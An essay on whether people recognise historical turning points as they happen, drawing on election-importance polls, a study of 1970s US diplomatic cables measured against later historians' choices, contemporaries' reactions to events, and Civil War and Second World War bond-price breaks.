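James Liu and colleagues (2005), in *Social Representations of Events and People in World History Across 12 Cultures*, asked six Asian and six Western samples to name the most important events in world history. Most answers concerned the recent past, and people named politics and war far more often than science or economic change. The two world wars dominated the lists. In the team's 2009 follow-up, the answers also included the September 11 attacks and the Iraq War.

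Both world wars took place in the century or so before the first study, about 2% of the 5,000 years since people began to write. Naming them shows a strong preference for recent events, but it is not quite chronocentrism, because a student in 2005 who chose the Second World War was placing the decisive moment in her grandparents' lives and not her own. Naming the September 11 attacks is a better example of chronocentrism, since they were only a few years old and nobody could yet know how much they would change.

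Some of this preference may also be justified. If events have become more important over time, recent centuries deserve a larger share of the list than earlier ones. Leaving out science and economics is harder to defend, because the industrial revolution changed daily life in more countries than either war did. People probably name events they learned about at school or saw in films, and both cover wars extensively.

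### The most important election of our lifetime

American politicians often call the coming election "the most important election of our lifetime". The journalist Jason Feifer searched old newspapers for versions of the phrase, and the earliest he found was from October 1805. In Bunk's *The Most Important Political Platitude of Our Lifetime (and Many Others)*, he describes how the Philadelphia *Aurora* urged voters to remove Thomas McKean, the governor of Pennsylvania, in "the most important election you have ever been called upon to attend", but McKean won. In 1923 a Tennessee newspaper made a similar claim about a vote on resurfacing the roads of Greene County. Feifer's earliest example of the exact modern phrase comes from a 1936 rally for the governor of Michigan, who lost.

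In each of the ten US presidential elections from 1976 to 2012, someone called that year's election the most important in history or said something similar. History News Network's *Is This the Most Important Election in History?* reprints a list of these remarks that *The New York Times* compiled in 2004. The list has examples from 1864, 1888 and 1924, and from all eight elections from 1976 to 2004, although a few of the speakers said only "one of the most important" or "may be". Joe Biden, Christopher Dodd and Barack Obama all used nearly the same words in the 2008 campaign, according to The American Scholar's *The Most Important Election in History*. Newt Gingrich called the 2012 election the most important since 1860, according to WHYY's *The greatest post in all our lifetimes*.

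All ten could have been right only if each election had mattered more than the one before. If their importance had been in random order, about three of the ten would have mattered more than every earlier one in the series, and fewer would have been the most important in an older voter's lifetime. The 1864 claim is easy to defend, because the Civil War was still going on and Abraham Lincoln might have lost, but the claims about 1996 now look weaker. The political scientist Ann Crigler told the Los Angeles Times, in *The most overused superlative ever*, that politicians say such things "to mobilize voters", so the claims are better evidence of what politicians think will work than of what they believe.

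Voters tend to agree with them. The Patriot Post's *The Most Important Election (Since the Last Election)* (2020) cites a YouGov survey of more than 6,500 Americans in which seven in ten said that the 2020 election was the most important of their lifetime. In Rasmussen Reports' *The Most Important Election in Your Lifetime* (2024), 73% of 2,008 likely voters said the same of the 2024 election. If the two samples represented the same people, at least 43% of them must have said so both times. The two answers are consistent if those people thought 2024 mattered even more than 2020. But a voter who was 50 in 2024 had lived through 13 presidential elections, and if elections had not been growing more important, there was only a 1 in 13 chance that the latest was the most important.

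Gallup has the longest record of asking a milder question, whether the outcome of this year's election matters "to you" more than in previous years, less, or about the same (*Presidential Election September Benchmark*, 2020). The table gives the percentage of registered voters who answered "more", with party figures from Gallup (2020).

| Year | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | President's party |
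|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 41 | 45 | 47 | Democratic |
| 2000 | 47 | 45 | 52 | Democratic |
| 2004 | 72 | 77 | 69 | Republican |
| 2008 | 74 | 80 | 74 | Republican |
| 2012 | 70 | 66 | 85 | Democratic |
| 2016 | 71 | 69 | 80 | Democratic |
| 2020 | 77 | 85 | 79 | Republican |

The share who said that the election mattered less never rose above 8%. If elections varied in importance without any trend, "less" should be about as common as "more" over seven elections. In each of these years, voters in the party that did not hold the presidency were more likely to answer "more" than voters in the president's party, though the gap in 1996 was tiny. Some voters were probably telling Gallup how much they wanted a change of president.

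The belief has not always been this common. In 1996 and 2000, most voters did not think the election mattered more than usual, but the share who did rose by 25 percentage points over the next four years. Gallup suggests that the disputed result of 2000, which the Supreme Court settled after a very close count, caused the rise. The September 11 attacks and the Iraq War may also have contributed.

Pew has asked voters a different question, whether it "really matters" who wins. Half said yes in 2000 and 83% in 2020, according to Pew Research Center's *Voters anxiously approach an unusual election* (2020). In a separate set of Pew figures, reposted by Giving Compass (2024), the share was 78% in October 2020 and 76% during the 2024 campaign, so the rise seems to have stopped. Voters can say yes without ranking one election above another, since every election could really matter. If the two parties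 have moved further apart since 2000, voters are right to say that more depends on who wins.

### How much a "yes" is worth

Small changes in a question can alter these results a great deal. In October 2004, 72% of voters told Gallup that the election mattered more to them than earlier ones. The same month, 90% agreed with a statement that the stakes were higher than in previous years (Carroll 2004, in *Public*). In 2008, 74% said the election mattered more to them, and Gallup's report on the stakes put agreement with the second statement at 92%. The questions differ slightly in meaning, but the higher figures probably also reflect people's tendency to agree with statements an interviewer reads out.

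The survey that included the question about chaos in America gives another reason for caution. *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence* reports that about 22% of respondents in 2022, and nearly 25% in 2024, at least somewhat agreed that Satan-worshipping paedophiles who run a global child sex trafficking operation control the American government, media and financial world. Some of them surely meant it. But if a quarter of Americans believed this, far more of them would probably act on it, so "somewhat agree" may often mean little more than a dislike of the people in charge.

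Predictions of the end of the world raise the same doubt. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) discusses an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people around the world said the end was near. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans they never expected to repay. By contrast, some of Miller's followers left their crops in the fields in 1844.

Voting is a less demanding test of sincerity, and the results are mixed. Between 1996 and 2016, turnout rose and fell almost exactly with the share of voters who told Gallup that the election mattered more (a correlation of 0.98). But this correlation covers only six elections, and much of it comes from the jump after 2000. In 2020, 77% said the election mattered more, so Gallup suggested that turnout would pass the recent high of nearly 62%, and it reached about two-thirds. Yet Pew Research Center's *Most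 Voters Say Harris Will Concede* (2024) reports that 53% of the people who did not vote in 2020 had said beforehand that they planned to, based on survey answers matched to voting records.

Billet and colleagues found that beliefs about the end of the world predict which policies people support, even after allowing for neuroticism, conservatism and religious fundamentalism. But people can support martial law in a questionnaire, just as they can state the belief itself, without having to act on it. Researchers could better estimate how common the belief is by asking people what they have done differently because of it, such as saving less for retirement or changing careers.

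## A test of contemporaries' judgement on two million diplomatic cables

In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) used almost two million cables that American diplomats sent in the 1970s to test an argument by the philosopher Arthur Danto. They tried to measure something close to how often people judge the importance of their own times correctly, which polls and collections of old quotations cannot show.

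### Danto's ideal chronicler

In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything the moment it happens, even what other people are thinking, and instantly writes a complete and accurate record of it. Danto argued that this record would still be inadequate as history, because historians describe events by referring to later ones. In May 1618 the chronicler could record that Protestants in Prague had thrown two of the emperor's officials out of a window, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, since nobody knew how long the war would last. The chronicler would also record Isaac Newton's birth like any other, since nobody knew what he would go on to do.

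The significance of an event depends on later events in the same way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a recent example in a column published in the Macau Daily Times as *If we are living through historic events, would we know?* In 2016, Republican senators blocked Merrick Garland, Barack Obama's nominee for the Supreme Court. Sunstein thinks this would have mattered much less if Hillary Clinton had won that year's presidential election.

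Virmajoki (2025), in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, objects that Danto confused the properties of events with the relations between them. On that view, the chronicler might have missed nothing about the day in Prague itself, just as a complete description of a girl need not mention that she will be a grandmother.

Robert Northcott accepts the examples in *What did Danto show?* (2026) but thinks they have little practical importance, because everyone already knows that some explanations have to wait. He discusses a second reason for delay, that people may not yet have the concept they need. For example, astronomers photographed black holes before anyone knew what the images showed.

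Danto was right that nobody can be certain of an event's significance at the time, but his argument does not rule out good guesses. A well-informed person in 1618 might have thought a long war likely. People who call their own time decisive are also making a forecast. Contemporaries did recognise the importance of some events at once, such as the fall of the Berlin Wall, but a thought experiment cannot show how often they do so.

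### How the test worked

An ideal test would have one team of experts rate every event as it happened and another team rate the same events by the same rules decades later. Risi and colleagues did not want to wait that long, so they looked for something similar in an archive. The State Department began storing its cables electronically in 1973, and at the time of the study researchers could read the 1,952,029 sent up to 1979. Almost anything important to American foreign policy probably appears in the collection, but most cables deal with routine business, such as officials' travel plans and embassy social functions. The researchers treated each cable as a stand-in for an event.

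The diplomats had not rated their cables for historical importance, so the researchers had to infer their judgement from how they handled the cables. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables and picked out 22 labels that seemed to go with importance or unimportance. Each label had a weight, and a cable's score was the sum of its labels' weights. The label "Cherokee", which meant that a cable needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state, raised the score, as did a "secret" classification. Labels for administrative business lowered it.

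The later judgement came from *Foreign Relations of the United States*, a series in which official historians publish the documents they consider most important, usually decades after the events. The historians had included 1,723 of the cables, fewer than one in a thousand.

To approximate Danto's chronicler, the researchers also trained a machine-learning model on the cables from 1973 to 1978 and tested it on those from 1979. The model used each cable's text as well as its labels. A separate program had found 500 topics in the text, each a group of words that tend to occur together, such as "Iraq", "Baghdad" and "Saddam". The model combined many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a cable. Each new tree corrected some of the errors of the earlier ones.

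This model had far less information than Danto's chronicler, since it had only the cables. But it had an advantage over anyone in 1979, because it was trained on choices that historians made decades later.

### The results for 1979

The official historians chose 168 of the 321,654 cables from 1979. The researchers ranked all the cables twice, once by the diplomats' score and once with the model. For each ranking, they picked the cut-off that gave the best result and counted the cables above it as flagged.

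Precision is the share of flagged cables that the historians chose, and recall is the share of the historians' choices that the ranking flagged. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A ranking gets a high F1 only if its precision and recall are both high. Flagging every cable would give perfect recall but very low precision, so F1 would be close to zero. The counts in the table come from Risi and colleagues, and the last three rows are calculated here from those counts.

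| | Diplomats' score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cables | 770 | 200 |
| Flagged and chosen (true positives) | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged but not chosen (false positives) | 753 | 173 |
| Chosen but not flagged (misses) | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| F1 | 0.036 | 0.147 |

The model's F1 score was about four times the diplomats'. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) shows a smaller gap, with 0.14 for the model and 0.05 for the diplomats, because its figure for the diplomats covers all seven years.

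The model and the diplomats' score mostly found different cables. The score caught 17 and the model 27, with 3 in common, so together they found 41 of the 168 and missed about three-quarters. The diplomats' score tended to overrate secret and urgent messages, such as reports of sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. The model gave more weight to subject matter. It ranked a cable titled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03%, although the diplomats had sent it without urgency and to a wide range of readers.

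One of the cables the model rated lowest was about a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. Its author had labelled it administrative and left it unclassified. Historians now see it as part of the history of gay rights, but it was the only cable of its kind they chose from those seven years, so the model had no similar examples to learn from. The cable's importance depends partly on what historians have come to care about since, which even perfect knowledge of 1970s diplomacy would not have revealed.

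### A strong signal that is mostly false alarms

Sunstein concluded from the study that the diplomats did better than chance, "but not a lot better". He relied on the finding that, over all seven years, the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to be chosen than the lowest-scoring ones. But the average cable had only a 0.09% chance of being chosen, so a 4% chance is more than 40 times the average.

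The 1979 counts give a similar result, also calculated for this report. The historians chose 0.052% of all the cables from that year (about 1 in 1,900) and 2.2% of the flagged ones (1 in 45), so a flagged cable was about 42 times more likely to be chosen than the average cable. The diplomats' score flagged 10.1% of the cables the historians chose and 0.234% of those they did not, which gives a Bayes factor of about 43.

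In odds, the calculation looks like this:

1 to 1,914 (prior odds) × 43 = about 1 to 44 (posterior odds)

Important cables were so rare that 98% of those the diplomats flagged were false alarms, even though a Bayes factor of 43 is good evidence by ordinary standards. The factor would have had to be above 1,900 for a flagged cable to be more likely than not to be chosen. The model's factor was about 299, and 173 of its 200 cables were still false alarms. If one cable in 20 had been worth choosing, the diplomats' factor of 43 would have made a flagged cable 69% likely to be one of them.

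The diplomats' score missed nine in ten of the important cables, so an unflagged cable was only slightly less likely than average to be chosen (0.047% against 0.052%). Likewise, if nobody seems to think they are living through something historic, that is only weak evidence that they aren't.

Risi and colleagues also ran the test on smaller samples from all seven years, each with every chosen cable and a different number of the others, picked at random. With equal numbers of each, the diplomats' score had an F1 of 0.86. This fell to 0.33 with 50 unchosen cables for every chosen one, to 0.24 with 100, and to 0.05 with the full collection. The diplomats' judgement was the same throughout, but adding unchosen cables led to more false alarms and no new successes. The next table shows the effect on precision if 17 of the 168 chosen cables from 1979 are still correctly flagged, along with 0.234%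 of the rest (calculated here).

| Unchosen cables for each chosen one | Expected false alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 98% |
| 50 | 20 | 46% |
| 100 | 39 | 30% |
| 1,914 (all of 1979) | 753 | 2.2% |

Even the full collection probably understates the problem, since archivists had thrown out many routine messages, such as those about visas and passports. A diplomat who read every message as it arrived would have had even more chances to raise a false alarm.

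Matthew Connelly, the historian on the team, told Scientific American that he thinks there is "a kind of narcissism of the present". The false alarms are weak evidence for that, because the researchers chose the cut-off, and a higher one would have produced fewer flags. The number 770 therefore can't show whether the diplomats themselves thought too many of their cables were important.

### Why the figures may be wrong

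The historians had not finished choosing cables. According to the State Department's *Status of the Foreign Relations of the United States Series*, the volume on the Iranian Revolution was still awaiting declassification at the end of 2020, as were volumes on Western Europe and on Japan and Korea. The first volume on the hostage crisis, which began in November 1979, came out only in November 2020. The revolution was one of the subjects that the diplomats' score ranked highest, so some of the 753 false alarms may be cables that belong in a volume not yet published. The totals are consistent with this: the historians had chosen 0.095% of the cables from 1973 to 1978 but only 0.052% of those from 1979.

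Politics has also affected the series. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the State Department admits in its own history of the series that a 1989 volume on Iran was too incomplete to publish without damaging the series's reputation. Criticism of that volume led to a 1991 law requiring a "thorough, accurate, and reliable" record. Even so, the department later held back another volume, on American covert action in Iran in the 1950s, because it was negotiating with Iran about nuclear technology (Federation of American Scientists).

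Another problem is that diplomats often sent many cables about one negotiation, and the historians had no reason to print them all. Risi and colleagues read the model's 200 flagged cables and found that 83 of the 173 false positives were on the same subjects as the true positives. Counting those as correct would raise the model's precision from 13.5% to 55% and, by the researchers' estimate, its F1 to 0.24. They did not report the same check for all 753 of the diplomats' false positives. If half were also on the right subjects, the diplomats' precision would be about 50% instead of 2%. The Bayes factor would rise much less, because many unflagged cables must have been on those subjects too.

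Some errors probably make the diplomats look like better judges than they were. The official historians set out to document how the government made foreign policy, which gave them a reason to prefer cables that went to the president or the secretary of state. The diplomats' score was also higher for such cables. Part of the factor of 43 may therefore come from a shared interest in powerful readers rather than from foresight about which events would matter.

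Secrecy and urgency are also poor measures of how much diplomats expected a cable to matter to historians. A diplomat might classify a cable to protect a source, or mark it urgent because a minister wanted an answer by the evening. No one knows how far historians agree with one another about which cables matter. If two teams of historians would have picked very different cables, no ranking could have scored well against either team's choices.

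This test differs most from claims about turning points in that the diplomats were judging cables rather than eras. They compared one day's business with another's within a period of seven years, and they received new cables to judge every day. Someone who says that this century is the most important in history is comparing whole centuries, most of which they have not seen, and has no earlier attempts to learn from. The factor of 43 therefore can't simply be applied to claims about AI, for example. The arithmetic still applies, because decisive eras are also rare if "decisive" means much.

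### Later studies

No one seems to have directly replicated the study, but other researchers have used the same archive to ask why American officials failed to foresee particular events. Connelly, Hicks and colleagues (2021) found in *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution* that American officials in Iran reported the protests against the shah but did not at first stress how serious the situation was.

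Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, looked at cables about Iran up to the fall of the shah's government in February 1979, and about Afghanistan up to the Soviet invasion that December. A language model turned each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers searched each 90-day period for cables unlike the others. These unusual cables were slightly more common in the first half of the period studied, when reports of student protests and strikes in Iran came to nothing. If warnings had been piling up, unusual cables should have become more common as the crises approached.

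On that evidence, an unusual cable was no sign that a turning point was near. But unusual cables are a crude measure of warning, and one of the most unusual was about the trade in dried apricots. Kern and colleagues also looked for sudden changes in what the cables as a whole were about. These changes became more frequent before both crises, but they were no more dramatic than earlier ones.

The original method may be more useful to archivists than to people trying to judge their own times. When the researchers adjusted their model to miss fewer important cables, it could discard 96% of the collection and keep 80% of the historians' choices, according to Scientific American. At those rates, a historian of 1979 would have about 12,900 cables to read, of which 134 would be worth choosing. That is about 1 in 96, a lower precision than the diplomats' score had, but a historian has time to read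 95 dull cables to find a good one.

Historians rarely test their own judgement in this way. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes tournaments in which historians would predict the contents of newly released documents and say how confident they are. Organisers could also ask several historians to choose the most important documents independently, which would show how far they agree. A simpler project would be to count how many of the 753 false alarms have appeared in the volumes published since 2019.

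## Turning points that people living through them saw, missed or imagined

The diplomats in the cable study were mostly sorting routine business, so their results can't show how people react to something as large as the fall of an empire. For famous events, a simpler check is to look up what people wrote in the following days or years and see when anyone first called the event decisive.

The date of an account matters a great deal in judging whether its writer recognised a turning point at the time. On 20 September 1792 a French revolutionary army stopped the Prussians at Valmy. The poet Johann Wolfgang von Goethe, who was travelling with the Prussian side, supposedly told the soldiers around him that a new epoch of world history began there that day, and that they could say they had been present. But he published this remark in 1822, thirty years later, when everyone knew about the Republic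 and Napoleon. A week after the battle, he wrote to a friend that he was glad to have seen it all, so that he could claim a very small part in this "important epoch". The letter shows that he thought the times important in 1792, but not that he thought world history had changed direction at Valmy.

### Seen at once

A Paris crowd captured the Bastille, a royal fortress and prison, on 14 July 1789. Two days later the British ambassador, John Sackville, called the events of that week "the greatest Revolution that we know anything of" in his *British Ambassador's Report*. On 30 July, only 16 days after the attack, the politician Charles James Fox wrote in *Fox to a friend on the French Revolution*, "How much the greatest event it is that ever happened in the world!" A reader of The Spectator (1940) suggested that Fox meant the whole Revolution, not just the Bastille.

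Seeing that an event is important is easier than seeing where it will lead. Sackville thought France was now a free country with a very limited monarch, and that very few people had died in the change. Within five years the revolutionaries had guillotined the king and thousands of other people. A Mr Jenkinson watched the attack on the Bastille and wouldn't have missed it for anything. The next day he wrote that he doubted a rumour that the king was about to visit Paris, but the king came two days later.

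The atomic bomb is an even clearer case, because some people recognised its importance before it existed. On 31 May 1945, the American war secretary, Henry Stimson, told a committee that the project meant "a new relationship of man to the universe". Scientists first tested a bomb in July. The public learned of it on 6 August, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima, and within two weeks the editor Norman Cousins published an essay called "Modern Man Is Obsolete". But in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, had dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine".

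On 10 November 1989, the day after East Germany opened the Berlin Wall, Anatoly Chernyaev, an adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote in his diary that a whole era in the history of the socialist system was over. He was right, and the Soviet Union itself broke up two years later. Almost nobody had predicted when the Wall would open. In January 1989 the East German leader, Erich Honecker, had said that it would still be standing in fifty or a hundred years if the reasons for it remained. Chernyaev recognised the turning point once it had happened, which is much easier than predicting it.

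### Missed or seen late

In 476 Odoacer, a general in Italy, deposed the boy emperor Romulus Augustulus and did not replace him. Schoolbooks date the end of the western Roman empire to this event. The historian Arnaldo Momigliano called it a "fall without noise", because people at the time seem to have paid little attention. Roman senators told the eastern emperor, Zeno, that one emperor was enough for both halves. Zeno still recognised an earlier western emperor, who lived until 480. More than forty years after the deposition, Marcellinus, an official in Constantinople, wrote the earliest surviving account that dates the end of the western empire to 476.

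Romans could recognise a disaster. When the Goths sacked Rome in 410, Jerome wrote in Bethlehem that the city which had taken the whole world was itself taken. By 476 generals had been choosing and removing emperors for decades, and Odoacer's coup that year probably changed very little for most Italians. It may be unfair to say they missed a turning point, since historians later chose 476 to mark the end of a long decline.

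People took even longer to notice the industrial revolution. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in March 1776, the same month that James Watt's improved steam engine went into commercial use. The historian E. A. Wrigley argued that Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo failed to foresee an industrial revolution and held a theory that ruled one out. In their day, food, timber, wool and most fuel came from the land. They reasoned that as the population grew, farmers would have to use worse land, each extra worker would produce less, and growth would eventually stop. Wrigley argued that coal prevented this by giving people far more energy than they could have got from trees on the same land.

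The classical economists had reasonable evidence for their view. Smith thought that Holland, then one of the richest countries in the world, was already close to its limit. British income per person probably grew by only about half a percent a year in the decades around 1800, or 22% over forty years. Someone living through those decades would have had trouble distinguishing this growth from the effects of a run of good harvests, especially since nobody was collecting the figures. Friedrich Engels wrote about an industrial revolution in England in 1845, but the phrase became common in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures appeared in 1884.

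New ideas can go unnoticed even when their announcement can be dated to the day. On 1 July 1858, members of the Linnean Society in London heard papers by Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace that explained evolution by natural selection. In May 1859 the society's president, Thomas Bell, said the past year had not brought any of the "striking discoveries" that at once revolutionise a science. Almost thirty years later Joseph Hooker, who had helped to arrange the reading, remembered intense interest, but this, like Goethe's account, is a late memory. The public argument began in November 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* and booksellers took all 1,250 copies on the first day.

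The Wright brothers first flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903, in front of five witnesses. A few newspapers printed short and inaccurate stories. The first good eyewitness account of their flying appeared in January 1905 in a beekeeping magazine. Its owner, Amos Root, was no aviation expert, but he had seen the brothers fly and thought the invention might outrank the motor car. A year later *Scientific American* still doubted the brothers' claims, and most people were convinced only when Wilbur Wright flew in France in August 1908. The sceptics had not seen the earlier flights, partly because the Wrights kept their work private while they looked for buyers.

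Risi and Sharma say that people immediately hailed both Einstein's special relativity and the structure of DNA as historic, which would count against the idea that discoveries tend to go unnoticed. Both examples are doubtful. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and was still working at the Swiss patent office four years later. Few newspapers reported the DNA paper in 1953, and biologists took several years to make much use of it. Experts do sometimes recognise a discovery's importance quickly. Physicists saw the importance of nuclear fission within weeks of its discovery in December 1938, although the public did not see it until Hiroshima.

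### Hailed and then forgotten

In October 1925 the governments of Germany, France, Belgium, Britain and Italy agreed at Locarno, in Switzerland, to guarantee Germany's western borders. The British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, called it the "real dividing line between the years of war and the years of peace". Three of the negotiators, including Chamberlain, won the Nobel Peace Prize. Hitler broke the treaty in March 1936 by sending troops into the Rhineland, and few people other than historians have heard of it now.

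Chamberlain may not have been foolish. If the Depression had been milder and Hitler had never come to power, historians might now treat 1925 as the year the First World War really ended. As Danto argued, an event's historical significance depends partly on what happens later.

In March 1989, two chemists at the University of Utah wrongly announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Cold fusion, as it was called, would have provided almost unlimited cheap energy, and state politicians voted $5 million for the research within weeks. Other laboratories could not repeat the result, and by November, the month the Berlin Wall fell, a government panel had found the evidence unconvincing.

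After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some American commentators wrote that World War III or IV had begun. In *Earning from History?*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2008) thought the comparison with a world war was better than it looked, because terrorists might get a nuclear weapon. He cited the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 20% a year. At that rate, the chance of no such explosion from 2008 to 2026 would have been about 2% (0.8 to the power of 18). American investors were calmer than the commentators. The Dow Jones share index fell by as much as 14% in the days after the attacks but regained its earlier level just over two months later.

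It is too soon to say whether the Covid pandemic was a turning point. In *Black Swans, Dragon Kings and Gray Rhinos*, Ferguson (2020) asked in May 2020 whether its consequences might be as large as those of the First World War, which killed nearly ten million people directly and ended four dynasties. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic led to almost 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. It therefore probably killed more people than the fighting in that war, but it has not caused any empire to fall.

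### How to find a turning point in prices

Letters and newspapers come from people who chose to write, and many wanted to persuade someone. Market prices avoid part of this problem because traders lose money when they misjudge events. Nobody can revise an old price in hindsight, as Goethe may have done with his remark.

In 1862 the Union government, which was short of money for the American Civil War, began to issue paper dollars that people could not exchange for gold. Holders of these "greenbacks" hoped to get gold for them after the war, but a longer and more expensive war made that less likely. The price of a greenback in gold therefore rose and fell with people's views of how the war was going. Willard, Guinnane and Rosen (1996), in *Turning Points in the Civil War*, studied the daily prices from New York's gold market, where clergymen, dentists and government clerks all speculated.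 (Abraham Lincoln wished that every one of the traders "had his devilish head shot off".)

An earlier economist, Wesley Mitchell, had looked at a graph of these prices and searched the news for explanations. This nearly always works, because there is always some news. Willard and colleagues wanted the prices to pick out the dates before they looked at any history. They started with an equation that predicts each day's price from the prices of the previous twelve trading days, and added a switch:

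ln pₜ = β₀ + β₁ ln pₜ₋₁ + … + β₁₂ ln pₜ₋₁₂ + γDₜ + error

Here p is the price of a greenback in gold, and β₁ to β₁₂ are the weights on the earlier prices. D is 0 before a chosen date and 1 from that date on. If γ is clearly different from zero, the price has shifted to a new level, which economists call a structural break.

The search had three steps:

1. Fit the equation without the switch to 100 trading days at a time, moving forward one day at a time through the war, and find the periods in which it works worst.
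2. In each of those periods, try the switch at every possible date.
3. Choose the date with the highest F statistic, which measures how much the switch reduces the equation's errors.

The researchers looked for changes that lasted at least 50 trading days, to exclude wild reactions to false rumours. A break found this way is probably within about four days of the true date.

The effect of a break builds up because each day's price depends on earlier ones. The long-run change is γ divided by 1 minus the sum of the twelve weights. The published figures imply that the weights add up to 0.95, so the long-run change is 20 times γ. For July 1863, this gives 1.56% / 0.05 = 31.2%, which is how far the price would have moved if nothing else had affected it. The price actually rose about 13% in a few days.

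| Date of break | Long-run change in price | News at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September 1862 | −8.8% | Battle of Antietam, Emancipation Proclamation |
| 8 January 1863 | −28.0% | Plan to issue $300 million more greenbacks |
| 6 July 1863 | +31.2% | Union victories at Gettysburg and Vicksburg |
| 27 August 1863 | −12.6% | None found |
| 12 July 1864 | +96.0% | Confederate raid on Washington fails |
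| 24 August 1864 | +8.0% | Rumours of a peace conference |
| 8 March 1865 | +52.0% | None found |

Gettysburg is on most historians' lists too. Traders also judged Antietam better than the *New York Herald*, which called it a turning point that practically meant the collapse of the rebellion. The price of greenbacks fell that week, and the war went on for another two and a half years. Willard and colleagues think the price fell mainly because Lincoln proclaimed that he would free the slaves in the rebel states, which ended any hope of an easy compromise.

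The largest break in the price of greenbacks came when Jubal Early's Confederate army turned back after getting within five miles of the White House. Most historians treat this as a minor event. The traders weren't necessarily wrong, since they were judging the future value of greenbacks, not the raid's place in history. Greenbacks were also so cheap by then that a small change in price was large in percentage terms.

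Several famous events are missing from the table, including the Second Battle of Bull Run and Lincoln's re-election in November 1864. After the Union victory at Chattanooga in 1863, the price rose by 3.17%, then lost almost all of that gain within days. People may still have thought a missing event was important. If most traders expected Lincoln to win, his victory gave them no reason to change their price.

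Prices of Confederate assets had different turning points from those of greenbacks. *Turning points in the US Civil War* (2000) examines Confederate bonds that investors traded in London from March 1863, and finds only two lasting breaks, one after Gettysburg and Vicksburg and the other after the fall of Atlanta in September 1864. The greenback results show no break at Atlanta's fall. Weidenmier (2002), in *Turning Points in the U.S. Civil War*, also found that the breaks in the price of Confederate money differed from those in greenbacks. Any claim that contemporaries recognised a turning point therefore needs to specify which contemporaries, and what they stood to lose.

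### Government bonds in the Second World War

Frey and Kucher (2000), in *History as Reflected in Capital Markets*, applied a similar method to the bonds of five governments. A government bond is a promise to repay a loan with interest, and its price falls when investors start to doubt it. Most countries at war controlled their markets, but in neutral Switzerland people could trade both sides' bonds freely, except for about two months in 1940 when the exchange closed. They had monthly prices from December 1933 (1928 for Swiss bonds) to December 1948, and looked for breaks in each country's prices after allowing for movements that affected all the bonds.

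The table shows their results for some of the main events, as percentage changes. A dash means that they found no break.

| Event | Germany | Austria | France | Belgium | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany annexes Austria, March 1938 | – | −46 | – | – | – |
| Germany invades Czechoslovakia, March 1939 | −17 | – | – | – | – |
| War begins, September 1939 | −39 | −46 | −25 | −10 | +3 |
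| Germany invades the Soviet Union, June 1941 | – | – | – | – | +4 |
| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | −5 | – | – | – | – |
| Stalingrad, November 1942 to February 1943 | −7 | – | – | +10 | – |
| Allies land in Normandy, June 1944 | – | – | +16 | +6 | – |
| Yalta conference, February 1945 | −34 | – | – | – | – |
| Germany surrenders, May 1945 | – | – | – | +7 | – |

The start of the war is the only event that appears in all five columns. Investors sold both German and French bonds, so they were not betting on either side to win. The German surrender had no visible effect on German bonds, presumably because investors had expected it for months. The Yalta conference affected them more, because the Allies decided there to divide Germany into occupation zones.

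Frey and Kucher list seven events that historians generally treat as turning points of the war in Europe. One of them, the invasion of France and the Low Countries, happened while the exchange was closed. Of the other six, only three coincide with a break in German bond prices: the start of the war, the American entry and Stalingrad. The most surprising of the three without a break is the invasion of the Soviet Union, which many historians regard as the decision that lost Germany the war. But in June 1941 many well-informed people expected the Soviet army to collapse within weeks. German bonds lost value steadily from the second half of that year, so investors may have changed their minds gradually.

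Some of the matches between breaks and events are loose. Frey and Kucher connect a 4% fall in French bonds in May 1936 with the German occupation of the Rhineland, but German troops had marched in on 7 March. They attribute an 8% rise in German bonds that summer to the Berlin Olympics, which made the Nazis look peaceful. That could be true, but anyone can find such an explanation after seeing the price. The larger breaks, such as those of March 1938 and September 1939, are much harder to dismiss.

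Market prices can also show that people expected an event. Frey and Waldenström (2007), in *Using Financial Markets to Analyze History*, compared bond prices in Zurich and Stockholm and concluded that investors had partly anticipated Germany's 1940 invasion of Norway.

### The summer of 1914

Historians have traced the causes of the First World War back to the 1870s, but investors hardly noticed them. Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, found that political events affected London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. He writes that the war came to investors as "a bolt from the blue".

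His later paper has the weekly figures. A Serb nationalist shot the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June 1914. Over the following week the yield on Austrian bonds fell from 4.71% to 4.65%. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets at the current price, so it rises when the price falls. The Austrian yield reached 4.94% by 17 July, which suggests that some investors had become nervous about Austria. But the yield on British government bonds was 3.33% on 24 July, the same as before the assassination. A week later it was 3.55%, which means the price had dropped by about 6%. Ferguson found no warning in the English-language press that the crisis might hurt financial markets until 22 July, when one appeared on page 19 of *The Times*.

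Once the danger was obvious, people understood it very quickly. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July 1914 and did not reopen until January, and *The Economist* wrote on 1 August that the City had "seen in a flash the meaning of war". People in Berlin in 1989 also had almost no warning and understood what was happening almost at once.

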